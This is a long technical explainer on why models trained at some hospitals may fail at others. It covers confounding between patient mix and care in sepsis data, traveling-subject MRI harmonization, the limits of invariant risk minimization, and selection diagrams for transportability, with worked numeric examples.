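In their example, 30% of patients at one hospital have sepsis and 70% at the other. At both hospitals, the sepsis flag is wrong for 10% of patients, and 30-day mortality is 80% with sepsis and 20% without it. Among flagged patients, 79% at the first hospital and 95% at the second have sepsis, so their mortality is 67.6% at the first and 77.3% at the second. The alternative model treats the flag as perfectly accurate and attributes the 9.6-point gap to care. Both models would produce the same records. But moving a septic patient from the first hospital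 to the second adds 9.6 points to the risk of death in the alternative model and doesn't change it in the model with flag errors.

The construction works for any model in which the biology is the same everywhere but the risk given the summary differs between hospitals. The second model treats the summary as the patient's true state and gives each hospital its own death rate for each summary value. When there are only two true states, such a gap in risk appears whenever patient mix differs, the summary is imperfect and the true state affects the outcome. These conditions are common in hospital data. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the 9.6-point gap with 80% power, but no sample size would be enough to identify its cause.

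Passing an invariance test doesn't prove shared biology either, because differences in care can cancel out within each group the model distinguishes. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so a pass still makes shared biology more plausible. Their proof also assumes that a patient's test result does not trigger a treatment that changes the outcome. High lactate, a blood marker of sepsis, often triggers such treatment, and they note that the problem then takes a different form.

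A similar limit applies within a single hospital. Agniel and colleagues' results on the timing of blood tests suggest dividing a test's information into a part from the patient's body and a part from the doctor's decision to order the test. But nobody knows what the test would have shown in patients who never had it. Shahin and colleagues give a small example in which two different assumptions about those patients fit all the records. Under one assumption, the test value and the decision to order the test together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome. Under the other, they carry 0.556 bits. The maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit.

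The data can still put an upper limit on the gap that patient mix could explain. In the flag example, if the flag were wrong for 2% of patients, patient mix could explain a gap of at most 2.9 points. At a 5% error rate the limit is 7.5 points, and at 10% it is 16 points. Patient mix alone can explain the 9.6-point gap only if the flag's error rate is at least about 6.3%. The error rate has to come from outside the data, for instance from experts who review a sample of charts.

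Better measurement can also settle the question. One way is to give every patient the same test at every hospital, provided that the test captures everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome. Another is to use two imperfect tests at two hospitals with different patient mixes, provided that there are only two true states, each test is equally accurate at both hospitals, and the tests' errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The records cannot confirm these assumptions, but most of them are about laboratory tests rather than how hospitals treat patients, so people can check them in a laboratory.

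### When diagnosis and hospital coincide

The problem is most severe when every patient with a disease comes from one hospital and every healthy person from another. Suppose some measurement averages 10 points higher at the first hospital. If the disease adds d points and the first hospital's scanner adds m, the data show only that d + m = 10, so the disease could account for all 10 points or none. In the equivalent design for genetic data, each processing batch contains only one experimental condition. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes this design as extreme but not uncommon.

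Invariance methods don't help here and can even select the wrong feature. Nearly every X-ray in the study by Zech and colleagues contained enough clues to identify its hospital. If all the patients at one hospital have the disease and none at the other do, a model that uses only those clues makes no errors at either hospital, so no other model could do better at either one. Invariant causal prediction, IRM and V-REx would all accept the clues. Removing every difference between the hospitals doesn't work either, because that also removes the differences due to disease. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* mentions clinical studies with this flaw whose models were highly accurate in training. Researchers eventually abandoned the data as useless.

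Partial overlap between sites is more common and leaves some room for analysis. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, define a site effect causally, as the difference between a person's measurement at one site and the measurement the same person would have had at another. Their method estimates it only from people with comparable counterparts at both sites, and gives no answer if there are too few. They applied it to 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people, using age, sex and continent to find counterparts. For 242 of the 351 pairs of datasets, fewer than 30 people remained. In one pair, one dataset was entirely female and the other entirely male, and their age ranges didn't overlap. A conventional test almost never found a site difference when overlap was low, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence that the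 sites were alike. Their own method found a site effect in 66.1% of the pairs it could compare.

Matching works only if the records include everything that influences both where a person is scanned and what the scan shows. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) makes this point about ABCD, a US brain-imaging study with 21 sites. Participants' demographics differ from site to site and probably also affect brain connectivity, so site effects are not identifiable unless the correction includes many such factors.

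### Scanning the same people at every site

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending the same people to every site. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) used such "traveling subjects" to separate measurement bias, an artifact of scanners and scanning procedures, from sampling bias, a form of patient mix that comes from differences between the people each site recruits.

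The researchers measured how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner. With 268 regions, each person has 35,778 such connections. Nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 went to 12 sites for a total of 411 scanning sessions. The main dataset had 805 other participants at nine sites, of whom 482 were healthy and the rest had depression, schizophrenia, autism or obsessive-compulsive disorder. For each connection, the team fitted two equations at once:

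- Traveling subject = overall average + individual difference + measurement bias of the site + noise
- Other participant = overall average + measurement bias of the site + sampling bias of the site + effect of the disorder + noise

Because the travelers are the same people at every site, differences between sites in their scans show only measurement bias. The second equation also includes measurement bias, so any site differences left after accounting for it must come from sampling bias. The team estimated the second equation only from sites that followed a common scanning protocol.

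| Source of variation | Typical size (standard deviation across connections) |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travelers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy participants | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, patients with depression | 0.021 |

A change of scanner typically altered a connection more than any of the three disorders did. The autism figure is less reliable than the others because all 49 autistic participants came from one site. The travelers' scans showed that site's measurement bias, but the estimated effect of autism still includes whatever was unusual about the site's autistic patients.

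Subtracting the estimated measurement bias from new data reduced that bias by 29%. ComBat, a standard correction that estimates site differences without separating the two kinds, reduced it by only 3%. The traveling-subject method had an advantage in this comparison because the same nine travelers supplied data for both the correction and the test, while ComBat used no traveler data. On independent data, ComBat gave the best models for detecting depression and predicting age, but it did worse than no correction for schizophrenia. The traveling-subject method did better than no correction in all three tasks.

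Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) found a different trade-off in *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*. They scanned 14 healthy people on four scanners, then used those scans to correct the brain volume measurements of 116 children with ADHD and 178 without it.

| Average size of the bias | No correction | Traveling subjects | ComBat |
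|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement bias | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Sampling bias, children without ADHD | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Sampling bias, children with ADHD | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.026 |

The traveling-subject correction removed 14% of the measurement bias, and its effect on sampling bias was small enough to be due to chance. ComBat removed much more of the measurement bias, but also about a third of the differences between the children themselves.

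Traveling-subject studies assume that a scanner affects patients and travelers in the same way, but in the ADHD study the travelers averaged 32 years old and the patients were children. Bridgeford and colleagues add that the travelers must not change between scans, unless the order of the sites is random or the researchers measure and adjust for the changes. The size of the scanner effect also depends on the equipment. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* compared two makes of scanner and attributed 11.8% of the variance in functional connectivity to the scanners, whereas an earlier study of eight sites had found 2.5%.

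The design is also slow and expensive. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* reports scans of 20 people on six machines each, and the project's first phase took more than two years, partly because of the pandemic. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington’s disease* replaced travelers with healthy people of similar demographics at each site. This is much cheaper, but it again assumes that matched people at different sites don't differ in unrecorded ways.

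### Evidence about the protocol itself

Nobody can have the same episode of sepsis at two hospitals, so researchers can't use traveling subjects to measure the effect of a sepsis protocol. Other information could distinguish between the two original explanations for hospital B.

| Extra information | Result if the protocol works | Result if it does nothing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team assesses severity from charts at both hospitals | 2/3 of B's patients are severe | 1/6 are severe | The charts contain what is needed to judge severity |
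| Records of which patients at B received the protocol | Treated patients do better than equally ill untreated ones | No difference | The records include every reason for treatment that also affects survival |
| B's mortality before it adopted the protocol | 30% | 15% | Patient mix and coding did not change at the same time |
| A trial at B that withholds the protocol from a random half of patients | 30% without it, 15% with it | 15% in both groups | Staff select patients and record deaths in the same way for both groups |

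Researchers need records of individual patients, because both explanations already include the fact that B has a protocol. New York State has required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols since 2013, and *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* uses reports from 192 of them that include how long staff took to complete a set of three early steps (a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics). With these data, researchers can compare patients within the same hospital. But as with intensive care, unrecorded reasons for treating some patients first would bias the comparison.

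Studying a dated change within one hospital avoids comparing hospitals, but the patients may change along with the protocol. *Decoding Sepsis* follows one hospital's protocol over 16 years, during which mortality fell from 26.5% to 13.6%, nearly the same drop as between A and B. The study attributes the drop to the protocol. Over the same period, the share of patients who went to intensive care fell from 58% to 24%. Better early treatment could explain this, but so could staff activating the protocol for milder and milder cases. *Implementation of a Sepsis Code Protocol at an Academic Institution in Colombia* reports a similar decline in mortality, from 22.5% to 13.4%, in a pilot study that also used earlier patients as its comparison.

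Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, tried to select patients by the same definition before and after a policy change. In October 2015, US hospitals had to start reporting whether they followed a federal set of sepsis treatment steps (SEP-1). The researchers noted that such programs almost always come with efforts to recognize sepsis earlier, which adds milder cases. They therefore ignored diagnosis codes and selected patients who had a blood culture order, abnormal vital signs or blood counts, and signs of organ failure. They left lactate out of the definition because doctors were testing for it increasingly often.

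Their data covered 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing rose from 55.1% of patients in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017, so practice did change. But the rate of death or discharge to hospice was 20.3% before the policy and 20.4% after, and severity of illness was about the same in both periods. In-hospital deaths fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%, so a study that counted only in-hospital deaths might have reported a benefit.

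This is good evidence against a large benefit from SEP-1, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. After adjustment for patients' condition, the odds of death or hospice fell immediately by an estimated 6%, with a confidence interval from a 30% reduction to a 29% increase. The policy also began everywhere at once, so no hospitals remained under the old rules for comparison. And doctors still decide when to order blood cultures, so the definition may not have been completely stable.

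Randomization addresses these problems more directly. If chance decides which patients receive a protocol, severity will be similar in both groups on average, whether or not anyone records it. When randomizing patients is impractical, hospitals can adopt the protocol at different dates in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Shahin and colleagues recommend such staggered changes for information that ordinary records lack. The definition of a patient still matters, though. If the protocol includes training staff to look for sepsis, each hospital that adopts it will start counting milder cases, even if the dates are random.

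## How many hospitals are needed, and how different must they be?

An invariance method can miss a relation between features and outcome that is the same at every hospital, including hospitals that supplied no training data. This can happen when other relations match by coincidence at the training hospitals and nowhere else. Each additional training hospital may expose such a coincidence. The number of hospitals needed depends on how many features have a site-dependent relation to the outcome, and on whether the method can combine those features into new ones.

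### A stable sum of two unstable readings

In an invented example, a model predicts which patients will deteriorate at hospitals A and B, where half of patients do. The records contain three measurements, each with noise of variance 1. At every hospital, a severity score averages 0.5 in patients who deteriorate and −0.5 in the others. Staff at A use a bedside scanner for the sickest patients, so image brightness there averages 1 in patients who deteriorate and −1 in the others. Brightness is unrelated to the outcome at B. The number of nursing notes is unrelated to the outcome at A, but at B it averages 1 in patients who deteriorate and −1 in the others.

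The sum of brightness and the number of notes is stable, although neither is stable alone. At both hospitals the sum averages 1 in patients who deteriorate and −1 in the others, with variance 2, so each extra unit adds the same amount to the log-odds of deterioration at both. IRM requires only that the same predictor be best at every training hospital, and a representation that keeps severity and the sum meets that requirement. At a third hospital, C, the association is reversed, and brightness and the number of notes each average −1 in patients who deteriorate and 1 in the others.

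| Rule | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy at C |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of brightness and notes | 76% | 8% |
| Severity and the sum | 81% | 19% |

All three rules satisfy the IRM constraint at A and B, and IRM selects the last because its training error is lowest. Ordinary logistic regression on equal numbers of patients from A and B gives the same rule, so IRM offers no improvement here. V-REx does not penalize the rule either, because its errors are equal at A and B.

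Adding C to the training data solves the problem. If the representation weights brightness by a and notes by b, the combination's average among patients who deteriorate is a at A, b at B and −(a + b) at C. These three averages are equal only if both weights are zero.

A search over subsets of the recorded columns, as in ICP, would reject brightness and notes even without C, because the coefficients on the separate columns differ between A and B. Without C, IRM mistakenly keeps brightness and notes because it can build new features.

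### One more hospital than spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the outcome y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities at every hospital. It comes with two groups of normally distributed features:

- Stable features have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² everywhere.
- Spurious features have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the hospital e.

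The model receives a mixture of the two groups and could in principle recover both from it. Suppose there are E training hospitals and d_e spurious dimensions. When the mixture and the representation are linear and the number of patients is unlimited, the result depends on whether E or d_e is larger.

If the number of hospitals, E, exceeds the number of spurious feature dimensions, d_e, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and gives a nonzero predictor ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. If E ≤ d_e and the hospitals' spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has lower training error than the best invariant rule. Perfectly optimized IRM would therefore choose a rule that uses spurious features over the best invariant rule.

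This follows from counting equations. Let p be a list of weights, one for each spurious dimension. The combination p·z of the spurious features z has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance |p|²σ_e², so its best coefficient in a logistic regression is 2(p·μ_e)/(|p|²σ_e²). The combination satisfies the IRM constraint if this coefficient is the same at every hospital, which requires p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for some constant c. This gives one equation per hospital and d_e weights to solve for, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than weights.

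Three hospitals and ten site-dependent features give three equations for ten weights. With c as an eleventh unknown, the solutions form a space of 11 − 3 = 8 dimensions. Seven of these carry no information about the outcome at any of the three hospitals, so the predictor gives them zero weight. The eighth predicts the outcome with the same coefficient at all three, and the predictor uses it. Ruling out this eighth dimension would take eleven hospitals. Medical images usually have more than ten such features, and the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues had only three hospital systems.

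Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three stable and six spurious dimensions. A model could reach 71.9% accuracy with the stable features and 99.8% with the spurious ones, as long as the spurious features kept their relation to the outcome. They then reversed that relation in the test data. With fewer than six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM. With exactly six, it occasionally found the best invariant rule, and with more than six, it came close to that rule. Even then, IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

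The count of eleven assumes that the ten features can vary independently. If a single scanner setting moves all ten together at every present and future hospital, there is effectively one spurious dimension, and two hospitals may be enough. The number of hospitals needed therefore depends on how many independent ways hospitals can differ, which nobody can determine from a list of features alone.

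### Rules that work only near the training hospitals

For neural networks, which are nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting equations no longer gives a guarantee. They construct a rule that uses only the stable features when an input's spurious features are close to those typical of the training hospitals, and otherwise behaves like ERM.

Almost all training patients fall in the first region, so the rule looks invariant and its IRM penalty is tiny. With 100 spurious dimensions and one reasonable choice of region size, at most about 4 in a million training patients fall outside it. We could not distinguish this rule from a truly invariant one with any realistic dataset. But at a hospital far enough from all the training hospitals, nearly every patient falls in the second region. If the spurious relations are strongly reversed at that hospital, the rule's error rate can exceed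 97%.

This theorem shows that a bad rule with a nearly perfect IRM score exists, but not that training a network would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize them. Images plausibly meet that condition when they reveal which hospital they came from, as the X-rays in the pneumonia study did.

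The obvious remedy is to train on hospitals that cover the whole range of possible sites. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do as well as IRM in the nonlinear case.

### When the practical version of IRM misses the invariance

Even when two hospitals are enough to identify the stable relation, IRMv1 can fail to find it. Kamath and colleagues show this with an example in which each feature has only two values. In a hospital version of the example, half of all patients deteriorate. A bedside sign predicts deterioration incorrectly for 10% of patients at every hospital. A flag in the chart is wrong for 20% at the first training hospital, 25% at the second and 90% at a new one. The errors in the sign and the flag are independent.

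IRM as originally defined predicts from the sign alone, but IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight λ does not. The table gives the chance of deterioration for patients with a positive sign.

| | Flag also positive | Flag negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate, first hospital | 97% | 69% |
| Actual rate, second hospital | 96% | 75% |
| Actual rate, new hospital | 50% | 99% |
| ERM prediction | 97% | 72% |
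| IRM prediction | 90% | 90% |
| IRMv1 prediction, very large λ | 98% | 65% |

IRMv1 relies on the flag even more than ERM does. Its penalty measures only how the loss changes when all predictions are rescaled by the same factor. At both training hospitals, the IRMv1 rule is slightly overconfident when the sign and flag agree and underconfident when they disagree. Shrinking the predictions would lower the loss in the first group and raise it by the same amount in the second, so the penalty is zero even though the actual rates differ between the hospitals.

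More hospitals do not remove this solution. Code the outcome as 1 or −1, and let a and b be the predictions for a patient with a positive sign when the flag is positive and negative. If the flag is wrong for a share β of patients, the penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation at two hospitals satisfies it at every possible hospital. Four rules that treat positive and negative findings symmetrically satisfy it. One predicts zero for everyone, and one uses only the sign, with a = b = 0.8. The other two, (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), use the flag. IRMv1 with a very large λ selects whichever of the four has the lowest training error.

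| Rule | Error at first hospital | Error at second hospital | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

These are average squared errors divided by two. (The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at the new hospital, but the predictions it lists give 0.30, which doesn't change the order of the three methods.) Raising λ makes IRMv1 worse here, even though it is the natural response to a model that still uses a spurious feature. A different set of hospitals would help. If the flag's error rate averaged between 29% and 71% across the training hospitals, the flag would be nearly useless in training and the rule based on the sign would have the lowest error.

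The failure also depends on how strongly the features predict the label. In the original colored-digit demonstration, where color predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, IRMv1 finds the right rule. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with the error rates of a failing case, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The gap in the table assumes perfect optimization, and real training did not fully reproduce it.

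The original form of IRM needs only two hospitals in this example. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two hospitals are enough if the features and outcome have finitely many values and the hospitals differ according to a sufficiently smooth formula. Under these conditions, a representation can group patients in only finitely many ways, and a wrong grouping passes IRM's test only by an exact coincidence. The count of eleven hospitals is higher because continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and with too few hospitals some wrong combinations always pass. The formula must also describe future hospitals, which is a strong assumption because nobody has observed them.

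There may also be several invariant rules. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two, where IRM selects the one with the lower training error, but that rule has the higher worst-case error elsewhere.

### The number of patients

With a limited number of patients, an exactly invariant relation will almost never look exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues tested the strict form of IRMv1, which requires the penalty to be exactly zero, on three environments from which it learns the right rule. They then changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, so that a rate of 25% became 24.5% in one environment and 25.5% in another. After this change, the strict form predicted zero for everyone. A practical method therefore has to tolerate small differences, and how much depends on the number of patients.

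Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how many patients a tolerant version of IRM needs, which depends on how the hospitals differ. If they differ only in recorded patient mix (covariate shift), IRM and ERM reach the same correct rule with similar numbers of patients, so there is no reason to expect IRM to help.

The methods differ when some features are consequences of the outcome or share an unobserved confounder with it. ERM then converges to the wrong rule however many patients it has. For linear models, IRM's coefficients come within a distance √ε of the correct ones with high probability if the number of patients exceeds

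(16L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

Here ε is the tolerance, |H| is the number of candidate models, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and L is a limit on how fast the loss can change when the predictions are rescaled. Halving the distance requires an ε four times smaller and therefore sixteen times as many patients. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough.

The guarantee also requires enough varied environments. If the outcome depends on its causes through a polynomial of degree p and there are n features, the number of environments must grow in proportion to n^p. For curved relations, a shortage of hospitals is therefore likely to be more serious than a shortage of patients. The proof assumes that the noise in the outcome has the same variance everywhere and that the correct rule is among the candidates.

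Ahuja and colleagues tested IRM and ERM on four versions of the colored-digit task, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. The two methods did about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better in the other three versions. But when a confounder linked color to the label, IRM still had a 45% test error, compared with 70% for ERM. Guessing would give 50%, so IRM had mostly learned to avoid a harmful rule without finding a good one.

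### The differences between hospitals

How much the hospitals differ matters as much as how many there are, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* In their main model, the outcome is a linear function of stable features plus noise. Each spurious feature is caused by the outcome and equals a slope times the outcome, plus noise. Only the slopes vary between hospitals. The separation Δ is the largest difference between any two hospitals in the slope of any one spurious feature.

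If the slopes are the same at every hospital, Δ is zero and the stable features cannot be identified, however many patients there are. In this model the hospitals then produce identical data, so fifty of them count as one environment. By contrast, the two sepsis hospitals visibly differed, and only the cause of the difference was unknown.

A large Δ is not enough either. In the example of brightness and nursing notes, each reading's slope differs by 1 between A and B, but the slope of their sum does not differ at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions, meaning weighted combinations of the spurious features. For every such combination, at least one pair of hospitals must have different slopes. In symbols, if μ_e is the list of slopes at hospital e, the matrix

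F = Σ over pairs of hospitals (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ

must have full rank. E hospitals supply at most E − 1 independent differences, so ten spurious features again require eleven hospitals.

This condition is sufficient, apart from exact coincidences, but not always necessary. In one set of simulations, Zhou and colleagues used four environments and 20 features, 4 of them stable. Full rank would have required 17 environments. With high separation, their method still found all 4 stable features, because each feature was a separate column and the method could check them one at a time. Hospital records with well-defined columns may therefore require far fewer hospitals than images do.

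The number of patients needed depends on the separation. If k of the d dimensions are stable, the critical number of patients per hospital is

n* = C · k(d − k) / (E · Δ²)

where C depends on the noise and on how evenly the spurious directions vary. With fewer than half of n*, no method can reliably get close to the stable features. With more than twice n*, some method can, and its error shrinks as patients are added. Halving Δ quadruples the requirement. Multiplying both sides by E shows that the total number of patients does not depend on the number of hospitals at a given separation, so extra hospitals that resemble the existing ones save nothing overall.

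The formula assumes that even the combination of features that varies least between hospitals varies in proportion to Δ. If one combination barely differs, it determines how many patients are needed, however much the others vary.

In the simulations, raising the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method found from 20% to 100%. Picking 4 of the 20 features at random would also find 20% on average, so at the lower separation the method did no better than chance. In other tests, which used colored digits and photographs rather than hospital data, more varied training data improved ERM about as much as it improved IRM. On colored digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 54% to 76% with ERM and from 61% to 84% with IRM, so the choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice of method.

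Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple check before blaming an algorithm. It measures each feature's correlation with the outcome at every hospital, finds the range of those correlations across hospitals, and takes the median range over all features. If the median is small, data from different kinds of hospitals will probably help more than additional patients from similar ones. However, the check would miss the stable sum of brightness and notes. It can also make a stable cause look unstable, because correlations depend on patient mix. If an outcome equals severity plus noise of variance 1, its correlation with severity is 0.71 where severity has variance 1 and 0.89 where it has variance 4.

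### Enough data, but too much computation

The data may be enough to identify the stable features even when no practical algorithm can find them. An exhaustive search over sets of 4 features has to check 4,845 sets when there are 20 features, and more than 41 billion when there are 1,000. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

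They also prove a conditional result about the worst case. For certain artificial datasets, exhaustive search finds the single stable direction from a moderate number of samples, but any polynomial-time algorithm that found it even approximately would contradict a hypothesis about computation. This difficulty can arise with only two environments, even when they are very different from each other.

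The hypothesis is that someone can generate labeled data in which a few features together predict the outcome, and that exhaustive search can find those features but no fast algorithm can. Nobody has proved it. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network. Most researchers in the field believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its hardness implies their hypothesis.

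Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns datasets designed to be difficult. Zhou and colleagues list several conditions under which efficient methods work well, for instance when the correlation between spurious features and the outcome visibly changes across environments but the correlation for stable features does not. Their result shows that more patients and more varied hospitals cannot guarantee success, but it doesn't show that hospital data are hard in this sense.

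### Is the hospital the right group?

All these results assume that the groups are already defined. Researchers usually group patients by hospital because the records include it, but the relevant differences may be between other groups, such as departments within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the inpatient wards and emergency department used different scanners and had different pneumonia rates.

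Grouping by hospital can hide a spurious feature. Suppose an image marker is wrong about the diagnosis for 10% of patients on one type of scanner and 50% on another, and two hospitals each use both types equally. The marker is then wrong for 30% of patients at both hospitals, so it appears stable, but it would fail at a hospital with only the second type. Grouping by scanner would expose the problem. Dividing hospitals by scanner or year might also supply some of the extra environments the theory requires.

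But dividing patients badly can make a real cause look unstable. Suppose that at every hospital, 20% of patients with a given severity score deteriorate. Of those who deteriorate, 60% stay longer than a week, compared with 10% of the others. If an analyst groups patients by length of stay, the risk at that score is 60% in the long-stay group and 10% in the short-stay group. Severity then fails the test because length of stay is a consequence of the outcome. Grouping by department can cause a similar problem if doctors choose the department using signs of illness that the records omit.

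Some methods try to infer the groups from the data. They typically train an ordinary model, divide the patients into groups in which its errors follow different patterns, and then apply an invariance penalty to those groups. This cannot work in general without further information. To see why, suppose the bedside sign and chart flag have new error rates, and the records come from two equal-sized groups with missing labels.

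| | If the sign is stable | If the flag is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Sign is wrong, first and second group | 20% and 20% | 10% and 30% |
| Flag is wrong, first and second group | 10% and 30% | 20% and 20% |
| Sign is wrong, all patients | 20% | 20% |
| Flag is wrong, all patients | 20% | 20% |
| Both are wrong, all patients | 4% | 4% |

If errors in the sign and flag are independent within each group, the pooled records are identical in the two cases. A method that uses only those records must give the same answer in both, so it cannot find the stable feature in both, however many patients are added. An unrestricted search for groups can even make any imperfect feature look unstable by putting the patients it classifies correctly in one group and the rest in another.

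Auxiliary information can help identify which feature is spurious. If the records include the scanner type and it matches the missing groups, comparing patients by scanner shows which error rate changes. The analyst still has to assume that the stable relation does not change with the scanner. Calendar year would be riskier if treatment improved over the same period, because a real policy effect would then make severity look like a spurious feature.

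## Can the modeler declare which differences to keep?

Invariance methods drop a relation that changes between the training hospitals, whether the change comes from a scanner or better care. A modeler who knows something about the hospitals may want to treat these two cases differently. One way is to declare in advance which parts of the process that generates the data may differ between hospitals, then build a model that guards against those differences and can use everything else.

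### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, introduced the selection diagram, a notation for such declarations. It is a causal graph with extra nodes called selection variables. An arrow from a selection variable to blood pressure, for example, means that the mechanism for blood pressure may differ between populations. Where there is no such arrow, the modeler assumes that the mechanism is the same in every population. If every variable has such an arrow, the populations have no mechanism in common, and results from one cannot be carried over to another.

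The notation was meant for transportability, the question of whether a treatment effect measured in one population can be worked out for another. Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York. They know that language skills differ between the cities, but they did not record age. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, the average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may not apply, because age can alter how people respond to treatment. The two situations can produce identical records, but they have different selection diagrams and need different calculations.

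The two explanations for the sepsis death rates at hospitals A and B differ in the same way. The arrow points to death if B's protocol works, and to severity if B just has milder cases. When nobody has recorded severity, the modeler has to know where the arrow belongs, because the data cannot show it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, admit that this takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph does, but they consider it a prerequisite for justifying any transfer between populations. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard setting also assumes that both populations have the same variables and the same graph, and that the modeler knows which mechanisms differ. Hospitals that keep different records don't meet the first condition.

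### A small graph with aspirin in it

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) adapted selection diagrams to prediction in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. They call a prediction stable if the outcome is independent of the selection variables given the prediction's inputs, so that knowing the hospital adds no information about the outcome. Invariant causal prediction tests for this independence in data from the training hospitals. With a selection diagram, the modeler checks for it in the graph, so the check can cover a change that does not appear in the training hospitals' data.

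Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but the records omit smoking. The only mechanism that differs between hospitals is the policy for prescribing aspirin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients at every hospital smoke. Cancer affects 35% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers, so 20% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. Aspirin halves both rates. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers, while Hospital 2 gives it to half of each group.

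| Patient | Cancer risk at Hospital 1 | Cancer risk at Hospital 2 | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, takes aspirin | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| No pain, takes aspirin | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 3% | 6% | 6% |

At Hospital 1, patients who take aspirin are more likely to smoke, so taking aspirin raises a patient's estimated risk. Aspirin use is unrelated to smoking at Hospital 2, so a model trained at Hospital 1 on both aspirin and chest pain is wrong there. Dropping aspirin does not fix this, because the link between chest pain and risk depends on how many patients with cancer take a painkiller. The risk given chest pain alone is 45% at Hospital 1 and 50% at Hospital 2. The only stable choice is to use no features, which gives every patient a risk of 20%.

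The last column avoids this loss. The probability of any combination of smoking, cancer, aspirin and pain is a product of four factors:

P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(aspirin | smoking) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Only the third factor depends on the hospital. Deleting it and adding up over smokers and nonsmokers leaves

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

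The symbol do(aspirin) means that the calculation uses each patient's recorded aspirin use but treats it as if someone had set it regardless of smoking. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the product is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 with cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 without it, so the risk of cancer is 50%. The formula still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer uses it as a clue to smoking.

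The general version replaces aspirin with a set M of mutable variables, those whose mechanisms the modeler declares may change. The prediction is P(Y | do(M), Z), where Z contains other features. In the graph, do(M) deletes every arrow into the variables in M. The selection variables have arrows only into M, so this disconnects them from the outcome, and changes in the mechanisms of M cannot affect the prediction. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that such a prediction exists whenever a stable set of features exists, and sometimes when none does.

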